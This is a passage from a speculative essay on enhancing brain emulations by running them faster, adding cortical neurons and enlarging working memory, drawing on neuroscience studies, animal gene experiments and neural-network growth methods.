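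Running a brain faster also makes any problems that come with age appear sooner. Someone scanned at 40 and run at five times natural speed would reach a subjective age of 100 in 12 years. At a thousand times natural speed, it would take about three weeks. Natural selection has never acted on human memory after 200 years of use, so the slow faults that short trials miss could appear even in an unaltered brain.

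Isolation could become a problem much earlier. At five times natural speed, a colleague's eight-hour night lasts 40 subjective hours, and at a thousand times, an hour's wait for an email lasts six subjective weeks. One commenter in the same discussion believes that an upload would need a simulated body and a stimulating environment to stay sane. Studies of prisoners in solitary confinement and crews at polar stations cannot show what decades of isolation would do to a mind in comfortable surroundings. An emulation could slow down to talk to people, or pause while it waited, without feeling the pause. It could also live among other emulations running at the same speed, although each would need thousands of chips of its own.

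## Adding cortical neurons

Adding neurons to the cortex might help with problems that are beyond a person, whereas running the brain faster does not. There is some hope of this because people with larger brains score slightly better on intelligence tests, and humans have more neurons in the cortex than almost any other animal.

### Brain size and test scores

The first study to compare intelligence scores with brain volumes from MRI scans found a correlation of 0.51 in men, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but it included only 20 men. Michael McDaniel pooled 33 samples in 2005 and got 0.33, and Jakob Pietschnig's group pooled 120 in 2015 and got 0.24. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates then reanalysed a fifth of Pietschnig's samples, got 0.31, and argued that the true correlation is about 0.40 when intelligence is measured with good tests.

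Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, tried to settle the matter by choosing and combining data from 194 samples, with more than 26,000 people, in 432 reasonable ways. Most gave a correlation between brain volume and IQ in the mid-0.20s, and the extremes were 0.10 and 0.37. Their best estimate was again 0.24, which may be slightly high because researchers are more likely to report a correlation when they find one.

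A single large sample avoids some of these problems. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) registered their analysis in advance and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and reasoning scores in 13,608 British adults. The correlation came mainly from grey matter, which suits a proposal to add neurons. However, they used one short reasoning test, which measures intelligence poorly. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests into one score. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that this score correlated with brain volume at 0.276 in 18,426 people from the same research programme.

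The correlation could still come from something else, such as wealthy parents who provide both good food and good schools. Comparing siblings removes most such differences between families. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a within-family correlation of 0.18 among 1,022 people. In a second sample of 2,698 people, where they had only head circumference, the correlation was 0.19. Earlier brain-scan studies of siblings did not find this tendency, but each had fewer than 100 people.

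Genetic data provide another test of whether larger brains make people more intelligent. If they do, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise intelligence, while many variants that raise intelligence should not affect brain size. Lee and Morris (2025) report roughly this pattern. All 24 variants with the clearest effect on brain volume shifted intelligence in the same direction. Of the 243 with the clearest effect on intelligence, only 151 shifted brain volume in the same direction. The pattern weakened once larger studies had found more variants for brain size. Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but that volume may be a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

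Neuron size might also explain why bigger brains do better. Natalia Goriounova and colleagues studied tissue that surgeons had removed from patients' temporal lobes, and reported in 2018 that patients with higher IQ scores had larger neurons with longer branches. If neuron size is the cause, adding more neurons of the same size would not address it.

### From a correlation to a prediction

Suppose that the correlation $r$ is entirely causal and holds for brains of any size. The expected gain in IQ points from a larger brain is then

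$$\text{gain} = r \times \frac{\text{added volume}}{\text{standard deviation of volume}} \times 15$$

because IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Brain volumes have a standard deviation of roughly 10% of the average, so 50% more volume is five standard deviations. With $r = 0.24$, the gain is $0.24 \times 5 \times 15 = 18$ points.

| Correlation used | Gain from 50% more volume |
|---|---|
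| 0.10 (lowest reasonable estimate) | 7.5 points |
| 0.18 (within families) | 13.5 points |
| 0.24 (best overall estimate) | 18 points |
| 0.37 (highest reasonable estimate) | 28 points |

There are good reasons not to believe the figure of 18 points. A gain of that size would take someone from the middle of the population to about the top eighth, which would be well worth having but far short of superintelligence.

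Extrapolating from these studies to a brain 50% larger than average goes much too far. If brain volumes follow a bell curve, only about one person in 3.5 million has a brain that large, so the samples contain essentially none of them. Extra volume could stop helping, or start doing harm, at 25% above average, and these studies would not show it.

The formula also fails an easy check. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, which should give men an advantage of 3.6 points. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, the real difference in average intelligence is very small or zero, probably because other features of the brain compensate. (Some test designers have also dropped questions that favour one sex, which makes the check less clean.)

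Brain volume is also not the same as neuron count. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that mice with larger brains did not have more neurons. In 1997 Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Gundersen counted neurons in the cortex of 94 Danes who had died without brain disease, and found that the number varied by more than a factor of two. A cortex with 50% more neurons than average may therefore be much less unusual than a brain with 50% more volume. Unfortunately, the people in the study had not taken IQ tests.

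The most serious objection is that all these brains developed with their extra neurons, which were present before birth, formed connections along with the rest, and had a whole childhood in which to learn. The effects of removing tissue show how much this history matters. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy in a child. Some of these patients grow up to speak and reason almost normally, and others have severe disabilities. The formula predicts a loss of 18 points for each of them, whatever their age or illness. There is no reason to trust its predictions more for adding the same amount of tissue.

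### Neurons across species

The neuroscientist Herculano-Houzel made comparisons of neuron counts between species much more reliable. Her method dissolves brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, stains the neuronal ones, and counts a sample. The table gives her laboratory's approximate counts for the cortex, except for the pilot whale's, which another group made under the microscope.

| Animal | Neurons in the cortex |
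|---|---|
| Mouse | 14 million |
| Cat | 250 million |
| Dog | 530 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 1.7 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 16 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion |

She counts neurons instead of weighing brains because a heavier cortex can have fewer neurons. An elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has about a third as many. The elephant's whole brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because rodents' neurons get bigger as their brains do. Primate brains grow roughly in proportion to their number of neurons, so humans fit a great many into a head of moderate size.

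The ranking matches most people's idea of which animals are clever, except for the pilot whale. Herculano-Houzel doubts the whale count, and whales may use their cortex for things that people don't test. Even if the count is wrong, the table doesn't show what extra neurons would do for a human, because species also differ in wiring, body, length of childhood and much else, and none of these animals gained its extra neurons as an adult.

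### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Experimenters can enlarge an animal's cortex, and most have used ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have. The gene makes progenitors, the cells that divide to produce neurons, multiply more before birth. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* describes how ARHGAP11B arose from the partial duplication of an older gene, after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

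Lei Xing, Wieland Huttner and colleagues gave mice the gene and tested them as adults. MPI-CBG's *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter* reports that the cortex stayed enlarged. When the experimenters moved the water to a different corner of the cage every day, the altered mice made fewer mistakes than normal mice in finding it. Mouse Genome Informatics, a database of mutant mice, has an entry matching these animals that lists extra neurons only in the upper layers of the cortex. These layers mostly connect one cortical area to another. The altered mice did no better than normal mice in a maze or at remembering where they had received a shock.

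The gain was real but narrow, and it was the opposite of what happened in several mice with altered synapses, which remembered better but had trouble relearning. The experimenters found no clear drawback to the added neurons. The mice that had them were less anxious and stayed longer in the brightly lit middle of an open box. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether predators such as owls could catch a mouse in the open.

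In a second strain of mice, a different human gene also enlarged and folded the cortex, and it improved the animals' cognitive ability (*Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice*). ARHGAP11B also affects animals with larger brains. Ferrets with the gene kept producing neurons for longer (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018, *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*). In marmosets, small monkeys with a smooth cortex, the gene made the cortex bigger and caused it to fold (Heide, Haffner and colleagues, 2020, *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*). The researchers examined the marmosets only as fetuses, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

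These experiments count against a very strict version of Algernon's law, since one gene was enough to enlarge a cortex, and the larger cortex worked. But humans already have this gene, and no further change of the same kind followed in our ancestors. The reason may be the energy a larger brain needs or the difficulty of giving birth to a larger head, neither of which would matter to an emulation. Or perhaps still more neurons would have made the brain work worse.

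### When the brain grows too much

Extra neurons can make a brain work worse. In 2014 Wei-Qun Fang, Nancy Ip and colleagues used a drug to increase the number of upper-layer neurons in mouse embryos, a change much like the one ARHGAP11B makes. The mice had an imbalance between excitation and inhibition and behaved in ways that resemble autism. Nobody has explained why the gene produced flexible mice and the drug produced impaired ones. The drug and the gene may have differed in how many neurons they added, or when.

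Some autistic children have unusually large brains early in life. Heather Hazlett and colleagues (2017) scanned 106 infants who had an older autistic sibling. In the 15 who later received a diagnosis, the surface of the cortex had grown unusually fast between 6 and 12 months, and the whole brain overgrew in the second year. Eric Courchesne and colleagues (2011) counted neurons in the prefrontal cortex of boys who had died and found 67% more in the autistic boys than in the others. Almost all cortical neurons form before birth, so the autistic boys were probably born with the excess.

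That study had only seven autistic boys and six without autism. David Amaral's group also found that only about 15% of autistic boys had disproportionately large brains. Those boys tended to have lower IQ scores than other autistic boys, the opposite of what the formula predicts. The overgrowth may not cause their difficulties, because a gene that disturbs development could produce both. Hemimegalencephaly, a rare condition in which one hemisphere grows much too large, usually comes with severe epilepsy. But the neurons in that hemisphere are malformed as well as numerous, so their number may not be the cause.

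In an emulation, the number of neurons matters less than whether they are suitably connected. An adult emulation has finished growing, so whoever adds neurons must also supply their connections.

### Copying circuits that already work

One way to get suitable connections is to copy them. Machine learning has a well-tested version of this. In 2015 Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens published Net2Net, a method for enlarging an artificial network without losing what it has learned. It duplicates a unit along with all its incoming connections, then halves the outgoing connections of both copies. If the original unit had activity $h$ and an outgoing connection of strength $w$, the next unit now receives

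$$\frac{w}{2}h + \frac{w}{2}h = wh$$

which is exactly what it received before. The bigger network starts out with the same behaviour as the small one and improves from there with more training.

Later researchers extended the idea to the transformer networks behind chatbots. In 2023 Andrea Gesmundo and Kaitlin Maile described six ways to enlarge a transformer without changing its output. Wenyu Du and colleagues (2024) grew a language model to seven billion parameters by stacking copies of a smaller one. It needed training on 194 billion words and word-pieces to match an ordinary model trained on 300 billion. Stacking changes the output at first, and further training repairs the damage. That may be acceptable in a language model, but a person would mind a great deal if it happened to their cortex, so the methods that leave output unchanged are the better guide for emulations.

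The halving trick also works for spiking neurons. A duplicate that receives the same spikes as the original fires at the same moments, so two half-strength synapses together deliver what one full-strength synapse did. Real synapses are unreliable, and the emulation would have to imitate this with random numbers. Giving both copies the same random numbers at first would keep the match exact.

Adding cortical neurons takes extra hardware mainly for their synapses, because synapse memory fills most of the chips in an emulation. If an engineer duplicates half the neurons, scattered through the cortex, each neuron has on average 1.5 versions. Every connection then needs a synapse for each pairing of sender and receiver, so the number of synapses grows by a factor of $1.5^2 = 2.25$. A cortex with 50% more neurons would therefore need more than twice the hardware. Duplicating whole regions, and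 letting each copy connect only to itself and to the outside, requires less. The factor is then closer to 1.5, because most cortical connections are local, but the original and its copy have to build any links between them later.

Forgetting to halve the connections would be dangerous. From recordings of rats, cats and monkeys, Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann estimated in 2018 that each spike sets off on average about 0.98 others. Call this number $m$. One spike from outside then leads to a total of

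$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} = 50$$

spikes before the activity dies away. Duplicating just 3% of the neurons at full strength would raise $m$ to about 1.01, and the activity would grow until something stopped it, as in a seizure. The brain's inhibition would react, so the true margin is probably wider than 2%. It is still a good reason to duplicate inhibitory neurons, about a fifth of the total, in the same proportion as the rest.

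Duplicate neurons bring no benefit while they remain identical. Two neurons with the same inputs, random numbers and update rules will always behave the same way. Chen's group added a little noise to make the copies diverge, and an engineer could do the same by giving each copy its own random numbers. But the enlarged brain would then no longer match the original exactly. If the two halves of a signal become completely independent, the average input stays the same while its variance falls by half. Cortical neurons often fire because of chance jumps in their input, so smoother input would mean fewer spikes, and the brain's own regulation might then increase excitation to compensate.

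Learning could change even sooner. Suppose that an experience strengthens a synapse by a fixed amount $\Delta$. If two half-strength synapses have replaced one, the total connection strengthens by $2\Delta$, so the person learns twice as fast from that experience, with more disturbance to old memories. If synapses instead change in proportion to their strength, the two changes add up to the original one, and learning is unaffected. Real synapses seem to do some of both. Weak synapses are also more likely to disappear, so halving synaptic strengths could lead the brain to prune the connections that the engineer had just installed. These problems might develop slowly, after the emulation has passed every test on the first day.

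No one can say how long the copies would take to become useful, since a brain has to manage with its own learning rules.

### Attaching untrained cortex

The alternative is to attach new cortex that has learned nothing. Sotala describes a related proposal for living people called the exocortex, an implant that connects to the brain and gradually takes over some of the cortex's work.

The engineer would first have to decide what the new area connects to. Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimated in 2022 that only about 6,200 long fibres link a typical pair of areas in the same hemisphere of the human cortex. One common map divides each hemisphere into 180 areas, so a new area with typical links to all the others on its side would need about 1.1 million fibres, a small number for software. Choosing which neurons to connect is harder, because in a growing brain chemical signals guide the fibres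 and early activity corrects wiring errors.

Untrained cortex would also send meaningless spikes into working circuits. The safe way to begin is to let it receive input but keep its output at zero. ControlNet, a 2023 method for adding new controls to an image generator, does something similar by attaching a trainable copy of part of the generator through connections that start at zero and grow as the copy learns. This would be harder in a brain, because no reward or failure can depend on the new tissue while it has no effect on behaviour. The tissue could learn to predict its input but not to be useful. Turning the output up would let it learn from reward and failure but would also raise the risk of confusion and seizures, so a sensible engineer would do it gradually and monitor $m$.

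Transplants show that foreign tissue can become part of a working brain, at least a young one. In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues put small clumps of human cortical tissue, grown in a dish, into the brains of newborn rats. The tissue grew to fill about a third of a hemisphere. Some of its neurons responded when the experimenters moved the rats' whiskers, and stimulating the transplanted neurons could change how much the rats sought a reward. The team found no seizures or memory problems, but also no improvement in the rats' abilities.

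The best evidence about adding neurons to an adult brain comes from the hippocampus, where adult mice keep making new ones. Amar Sahay and colleagues (2011) altered mice so that more of these neurons survived, and the mice became better at telling two similar places apart. Katherine Akers and colleagues (2014) increased the production of new neurons in adult mice just after the mice had learned to fear a place, and the mice forgot more of what they had learned, probably because new neurons compete for connections with the ones that hold the memory. An emulation would have the same problem. A person might lose memories, skills or attachments that matter more to them than a higher test score.

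New cortex might take as long to train as the original did. The prefrontal cortex keeps maturing into a person's twenties. If new tissue needed 20 subjective years, an emulation running at five times natural speed could finish in four. At the forum estimate of $8,000 per subjective hour at that speed, this would cost about $1.4 billion, not counting the chips for the extra neurons. Training might be shorter because an adult already has language and considerable knowledge with which to teach the new cortex. But adult synapses change less readily than a child's, so the engineer might have to make the new synapses more plastic than the existing ones around them.

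### What a larger cortex might do

Most writing about bigger brains says little about what their owners would do with them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, a 2025 essay, tries to be specific. He reasons from artificial networks, which have gained new abilities as they grew, and from animals. (He gives a cat about 100 million neurons, which is too few even for its cortex.)

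Human languages have around 30,000 common words, and Wolfram thinks a larger brain could handle many more concepts. Someone with such a brain might use a single word where we need a phrase. Technical jargon already works like this. It is quick, but it takes a long time to learn and makes it awkward to say anything slightly different. With more working memory, the person could also follow sentences with more nested clauses, and they might control more moving parts at once. People can fly helicopters, but nobody could fly a four-rotor drone until a computer took over most of the balancing.

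Wolfram also expects a bigger brain to get further in abstract subjects such as mathematics, but only within limits. In many systems, the only way to find out what will happen is to work through every step, which he calls computational irreducibility, and more neurons would not change that. He also doesn't think more neurons would let someone follow several trains of thought at once, because brains turn a great deal of input into one stream of decisions. He thinks thoughts that branch and merge would require a different architecture. Sotala's hope of more trains of thought therefore looks doubtful, at least if the new cortex copies the existing plan, because it would still feed into the same machinery for choosing what to do next.

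The comparison with artificial networks leaves out training data, which their makers also increased greatly as the networks grew. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of computation, a language model does best if its training text grows in proportion to its size. If brains followed the same rule, which nobody has tested, a 40-year-old whose cortex grew by half would need another 20 years of experience to make full use of it.

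## Enlarging working memory

Sotala hoped that extra hardware would give an emulation something like a larger working memory. Most people can hold only about four things in mind at once, which seems few for a brain with 86 billion neurons. More neurons should help if the brain lacks room to store things, but could make the problem worse if the difficulty is keeping memories apart and finding the right one.

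### How psychologists count to four

In a common test, a volunteer sees some coloured squares for about a tenth of a second. A second or so later one of them reappears, and she decides whether its colour has changed. Suppose that she remembers $K$ of the $N$ squares. If the test square is one of those, she answers correctly. If it isn't, she guesses "changed" with some probability $g$. She therefore reports real changes at a rate $H$ and imaginary ones at a rate $F$, where

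$$H = \frac{K}{N} + \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)g \qquad F = \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)g$$

Subtracting the false alarm rate $F$ from the hit rate $H$ corrects for guessing and gives $K = N(H-F)$, where $N is the number of squares shown. Someone who sees six squares, notices 75% of the changes and raises a false alarm 15% of the time has a $K$ of 3.6.

In 1956 George Miller put the limit of working memory at about seven items, but people can get to seven by grouping items or repeating them silently. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made both tricks difficult and found that estimates clustered around four. *On ways to overcome the magical capacity limit of working memory* (Turi, Alekseichuk and Paulus, 2018) gives a range of three to five for things people see.

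Paul Bays and Masud Husain argued in 2008 that working memory is a resource people divide among however many items they try to remember, with no fixed limit on the number. Each extra item makes the others less precise. In *Representation and computation in visual working memory* (2024), Bays, Schneegans and colleagues point out that memory is noisier for two items than for one, which would not happen in a store with four perfect slots. They also object to $K$ because its formula assumes that people remember a square either fully or not at all.

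In the simplest version of the resource view, the variance of a person's errors is proportional to the number of items, $N$, so the typical error grows as $\sqrt{N}$. The typical error is then twice as large for four colours as for one. Doubling the resource would let someone remember eight colours as well as they now remember four, or remember four with errors about 30% smaller.

People should also be able to remember more items by settling for vaguer memories. Zhang and Luck (2011), in *The Number and Quality of Representations in Working Memory*, gave volunteers incentives to do this and found no evidence that they could. Chantal Roggeman and colleagues (2014) reported that people could do it when told in advance how many items to expect. Supporters of slots now generally accept that memories vary in precision, so the argument is mostly about whether there is also an upper limit on their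 number. Working out what an engineer would have to change to raise the limit requires a model of the mechanism, which neither view provides.

### Activity that keeps itself going

Working memory may hold items through persistent activity. Neurons that respond to the same colour or place excite one another, so they can keep firing after the stimulus has gone. They also excite inhibitory neurons, which stop the activity from spreading but suppress the cells that hold other items. *Mechanism for top-down control of working memory capacity* (Edin, Klingberg and colleagues, 2009) models this process in the parietal cortex and finds that, with realistic settings, mutual inhibition limits capacity to between two and seven items. Excitation from the prefrontal cortex can counteract the inhibition and raise the limit. The results of a brain-scanning experiment matched the model's predictions.

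A crude version shows what an engineer might try. Let $S$ be the excitation that supports each item and $I$ the inhibition that it receives from every other item. With $n$ items, each survives only if

$$S > I(n-1)$$

If $S$ is 3.6 times $I$, the network can hold four items. Halving $I$ or doubling $S$ raises that to eight.

Halving the inhibition would degrade the memories. According to *Resources Underlying Visuo-Spatial Working Memory Enable Veridical Large Numerosity Perception*, models of this kind hold more items when inhibition is weak, but the items are noisier and coarser. Weak inhibition could also cause seizures if the engineer did not confine the change to the right circuits. Reasoning may suffer too. *Individual Differences in Relational Learning and Analogical Reasoning* describes a model that finds analogies, in which facts compete to enter working memory. Reducing inhibition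 makes the choice of facts more random, so the model can miss the analogy. However, inhibition in that model represents control of attention rather than any particular kind of synapse.

Doubling the excitation has a different risk. In self-sustaining networks, too much excitation can start activity that no stimulus caused, and the emulation would remember a square that was never there. It would be safer for the prefrontal cortex to boost excitation only when there is a lot to remember. The living brain already seems to do this, and Edin's group attributes part of the difference in working memory between people to the strength of the boost.

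Even with the right balance, similar items can merge. Suppose that one ring of neurons stores every colour as an angle on a colour wheel, and that two memories merge if they are within 30 degrees of each other. For $n$ random colours, the chance that at least two are that close is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{12}\right)^{n-1}$$

which is 70% for four colours and over 99.9% for eight. An engineer could use more neurons to make each memory narrower. But even if memories merged only within 15 degrees, eight colours would include a colliding pair 94% of the time.

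### Items that take turns

John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids such collisions by keeping its memories active at different times. Electrical activity in the brain rises and falls in rhythms, some slow and some fast. In their model, the cells for one item fire during one fast cycle, the cells for the next item fire in the following one, and the whole series repeats with each slow cycle. The capacity is the number of fast cycles that fit into a slow one:

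$$n = \frac{f_{\text{fast}}}{f_{\text{slow}}}$$

A fast rhythm of 40 Hz and a slow one of 6 Hz give 6.7, or six complete items. To hold 12, an engineer could slow the slow rhythm to 3.3 Hz or speed up the fast one to 72 Hz. (Running the whole emulation faster would multiply both frequencies by the same factor and leave the capacity unchanged.)

Both rhythms arise from the properties of many cells and synapses, so no single number in an emulation sets either one. To change a rhythm, an engineer would have to change those properties, which other processes also depend on.

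At 3.3 Hz, the cells for each item would fire every 300 milliseconds instead of every 167. In the model, cells stay more excitable for a while after firing, which lets them fire again in the next slow cycle. That excitability would have to last 1.8 times as long. Turi and colleagues also warn that a rhythm that is too slow could delay reactions to the outside world, and that rhythms with similar frequencies may interfere with one another. At 3.3 Hz, the slow rhythm would be close to another band, at 1 to 3 Hz.

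Speeding up the fast rhythm to 72 Hz would shorten each item's turn from 25 milliseconds to 14. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* reports that groups of cells in the hippocampus take turns in windows of 10 to 30 milliseconds, so 14 may be possible but leaves less room for error. The faster rhythm could also change what the emulation learns about the order of events. Suppose the strengthening of a synapse between two cells falls off with the delay $t$ between their spikes as $e^{-t/20}$, with $t$ in milliseconds. At 40 Hz, an item's link to the next one strengthens by 29% of the maximum. At 72 Hz that rises to 50%, and the link to the item after next strengthens by 25%, almost as much as the link between neighbours did at 40 Hz. The emulation might start to skip steps in sequences it had learned.

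Experimenters have tried to change the slow rhythm in people by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp. *Increase in short-term memory capacity induced by down-regulating individual theta frequency* reports that slowing the rhythm helped memory. *The speed of parietal theta frequency drives visuospatial working memory capacity* (Wolinski, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) compared currents at 4 Hz and 7 Hz while 16 people remembered arrays of four to six squares. Compared with sham stimulation, $K$ rose by 0.36 at 4 Hz and fell by 0.43 at 7 Hz. The change appeared only for squares on the left, as expected from stimulating the right side of the brain. But there was no effect in another 16 people, who had the second electrode in a different place.

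The total difference of 0.8 items is also far smaller than the model predicts. Wolinski's team expected a difference of at least two items. With a fast rhythm of 40 Hz, the formula predicts 10 items at 4 Hz and 5.7 at 7 Hz, a difference of more than four. The current may have shifted the rhythm only slightly, but this is a guess because nobody recorded the volunteers' brain activity during stimulation.

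There are other reasons to doubt the model. *On cross-frequency phase-phase coupling between theta and gamma oscillations in the hippocampus* found in recordings that fast cycles drift relative to the slow cycle instead of starting at fixed points in it, which makes them a poor way to keep items in order. *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* cautions that the model may rest on a numerical coincidence, since the ratio of the two rhythms happens to be near Miller's seven. Even that match is not very striking, because according to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, Lisman and Idiart allowed the slow rhythm to range from 5 to 12 Hz, which with a 40 Hz fast rhythm gives a capacity of about three to eight.

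### A gate that has to learn

A working memory also needs a way to let in relevant information and keep out the rest. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank proposed in 2006 that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a gate for the prefrontal cortex. In their model, the prefrontal cortex contains separate clusters of neurons called stripes. A stripe takes in new information when its gate opens and holds it while the gate is closed. A second set of gates controls which stripe the brain reads from. The network learns when to open each gate from changes in dopamine, which rises after unexpectedly good results and falls after unexpectedly bad ones.

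An engineer could make the gates open more readily, but then distractions would overwrite useful information. Adding stripes looks more promising. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025) tested how much extra stripes help a network that has to learn to use them. Each trial presented up to four coloured bars, one at a time, each at a different angle. The network then received one of the angles again and had to reproduce the matching colour. Each network trained on 50,000 trials, and the results are averages over at least 80 networks.

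Some networks could also chunk, which here means merging two similar colours into one stripe and remembering both a little less precisely. On the four-bar task, chunking networks with four stripes made fewer errors than ordinary networks with the same number, even though the ordinary ones had room for every bar. Soni and Frank then gave the ordinary networks eight stripes and the chunking networks only two. The eight-stripe networks guessed slightly less often, but their answers were less precise because they often read from several stripes at once (2.53 on average, compared with 1.08 for the two-stripe networks) and so blended the right colour with wrong ones.

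Soni and Frank explain this as a problem of credit assignment. When an answer is good, the dopamine signal reinforces every gate that recently opened, including those that did nothing useful. With more gates, the network takes longer to learn which ones mattered. A chunking network uses the same stripe repeatedly, so it gets more practice with that stripe.

The two-stripe networks used chunking and the eight-stripe networks did not, so the comparison shows that six extra stripes were a poor substitute for chunking, but not that eight stripes are worse than two in otherwise identical networks. Soni and Frank also left out trials on which a network gave no answer, which were about 24% of trials for the two-stripe networks and 12% for the eight-stripe ones. If those trials count as failures, the two-stripe networks did better only if their answers were precise at least 1.16 times as often as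 those of the eight-stripe networks.

Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. A network that opens gates at random must avoid overwriting the first of $N$ items and then read from the right one of $n$ stripes. They give the probability of this as

$$\frac{(n-1)^{N-1}}{n^N}$$

and say that it falls as stripes are added. In fact it rises until there are as many stripes as items, and only then falls.

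| Stripes | Chance of success with four items |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 10.5% |
| 8 | 8.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

By this measure, eight stripes are easier to learn with than two, but a hundred are a serious handicap, and the human prefrontal cortex probably has far more than that. Soni and Frank note that there are orders of magnitude more stripes than items people can hold. A brain with hundreds of stripes and a capacity of four items is probably not short of stripes, and this is a better argument than the comparison of two stripes with eight.

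The difficulty depends on how the network learns. Soni and Frank compare their gates to an operation that lets transformers select from many thousands of stored items. But the method that trains transformers assigns credit precisely, and an emulation that kept the brain's learning rules would lack that advantage. Unlike Soni and Frank's networks, the emulation would start with an adult's experience of managing working memory, but that experience would cover only the old stripes.

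### Whether a small capacity helps learning

Some researchers think a small working memory is useful in itself. Yaakov Kareev argued in the 1990s that it helps people notice correlations. Small samples tend to exaggerate a correlation, so someone who considers only about seven cases at a time will more often than not see a stronger relation than exists, and may notice it sooner. Kareev and colleagues also reported that people with smaller capacities detected correlations better.

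Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in 2005 that small samples also produce false alarms. If two quantities are unrelated, a sample of seven cases will still show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 25% of the time. With 14 cases, this happens about 7% of the time. A small memory is therefore an advantage only where missing a real pattern is much worse than believing in a false one.

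Jeffrey Elman made a different argument in 1993, suggesting that children may learn language well because they can't take in much at once. He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences with nested clauses. It failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when he wiped its memory every three or four words at first and lengthened the interval as training went on. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce this result in 1999, and found that their networks learned at least as well with full sentences from the beginning. Even if Elman was right, the benefit comes during childhood, so an emulation of an adult would already have it.

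### Whether a large capacity helps reasoning

The case for enlarging working memory rests mainly on the correlation between its capacity and measures of intelligence, which *Neural substrates of cognitive capacity limitations* (Buschman, Siegel and colleagues, 2011) describes as high. Estimates of the correlation vary with the method. Phillip Ackerman and colleagues pooled many studies in 2005 and got 0.48, and Michael Kane and colleagues replied with a reanalysis that gave 0.72. Both figures are much higher than the correlation between intelligence and brain volume. But hardly anyone has a capacity near eight items, so the data give no direct evidence about what doubling the typical capacity of about four would do.

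It is also unclear that people with high scores can hold more. *Précis of Characterizing the limits of visual working memory* (2019) asks whether people differ in capacity or in how consistently they use it. Someone who remembers four squares on 60% of trials and one square on the rest averages

$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.8$$

which looks the same as a fixed capacity of 2.8. Kirsten Adam and colleagues found in 2015 that failures of this kind, where a person remembers very little, strongly predicted overall scores. If that is most of the difference between people, an emulation could gain a good deal without any new capacity. Shulman's method of restarting a mind from a moment when it was working well might be enough.

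Training should help show whether a larger working memory makes people reason better. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice on a demanding memory task raised scores on a reasoning test. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues pooled 87 publications. They found that training improved performance on similar memory tasks but produced no convincing gain in reasoning compared with control groups that had done some other activity.

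That disappointing result may be only weak evidence about enhancement, because the training may never have enlarged anyone's capacity. In the best-known case, a student practised remembering digits for more than 230 hours in the late 1970s. He went from 7 digits to 79, largely by treating groups of them as running times, which he knew well. When Anders Ericsson and colleagues gave him letters instead, he could remember about six. He had learned to pack more into each item, but he could still hold no more items than before.

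Chimpanzees once seemed to show that a much larger working memory was possible. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, five numerals for about a fifth of a second, then covered them. He touched their positions in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students. Matsuzawa suggested that our ancestors had given up this ability in exchange for language, which would be the kind of trade-off that Algernon's law predicts. Ayumu's performance would also count against the idea that a shortage of brain tissue limits human working memory, since a chimpanzee's cortex is much smaller than ours.

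However, Ayumu had practised for years and the students had not. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) gave people extended practice at the same task, those people matched or outperformed him. This leaves no good evidence that chimpanzees have larger working memories than humans, so there is no trade-off to explain.

### Too little tissue, or too much to keep apart

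The best evidence that a shortage of tissue limits working memory comes from the two halves of the brain. Buschman's team recorded from neurons in monkeys that were looking for a change among two to five coloured squares. An extra square on the left made the monkeys worse at remembering the others on the left, but not those on the right. Memory Key's *Working memory capacity not 4 but 2+2* summarises the result as two separate capacities of two items each. If so, adding a third set of circuits might make room for two more items.

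But Buschman and colleagues also found that the loss happened as soon as the squares appeared. The items were already competing while the monkeys were taking them in, so more storage at a later stage would not have prevented the loss. The separation between the hemispheres may not be fixed either. Tschiersch, Umakantha and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands*, describe the two prefrontal hemispheres as redundant stores that change how they divide storage as demand changes.

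The limit seems to come more from how the brain controls memories and keeps them from interfering with each other than from a shortage of tissue. In all three models, capacity is limited by something that keeps memories apart: tolerance for inhibition, time within a cycle, or the ability to learn which gate to open. More neurons could make each memory more precise, and perhaps let people hold a few more items, but only if something also improved the control. The models don't prove that four items is the best limit. They are simplified, each may be partly right, and nobody has tested a human brain with twice the normal capacity.

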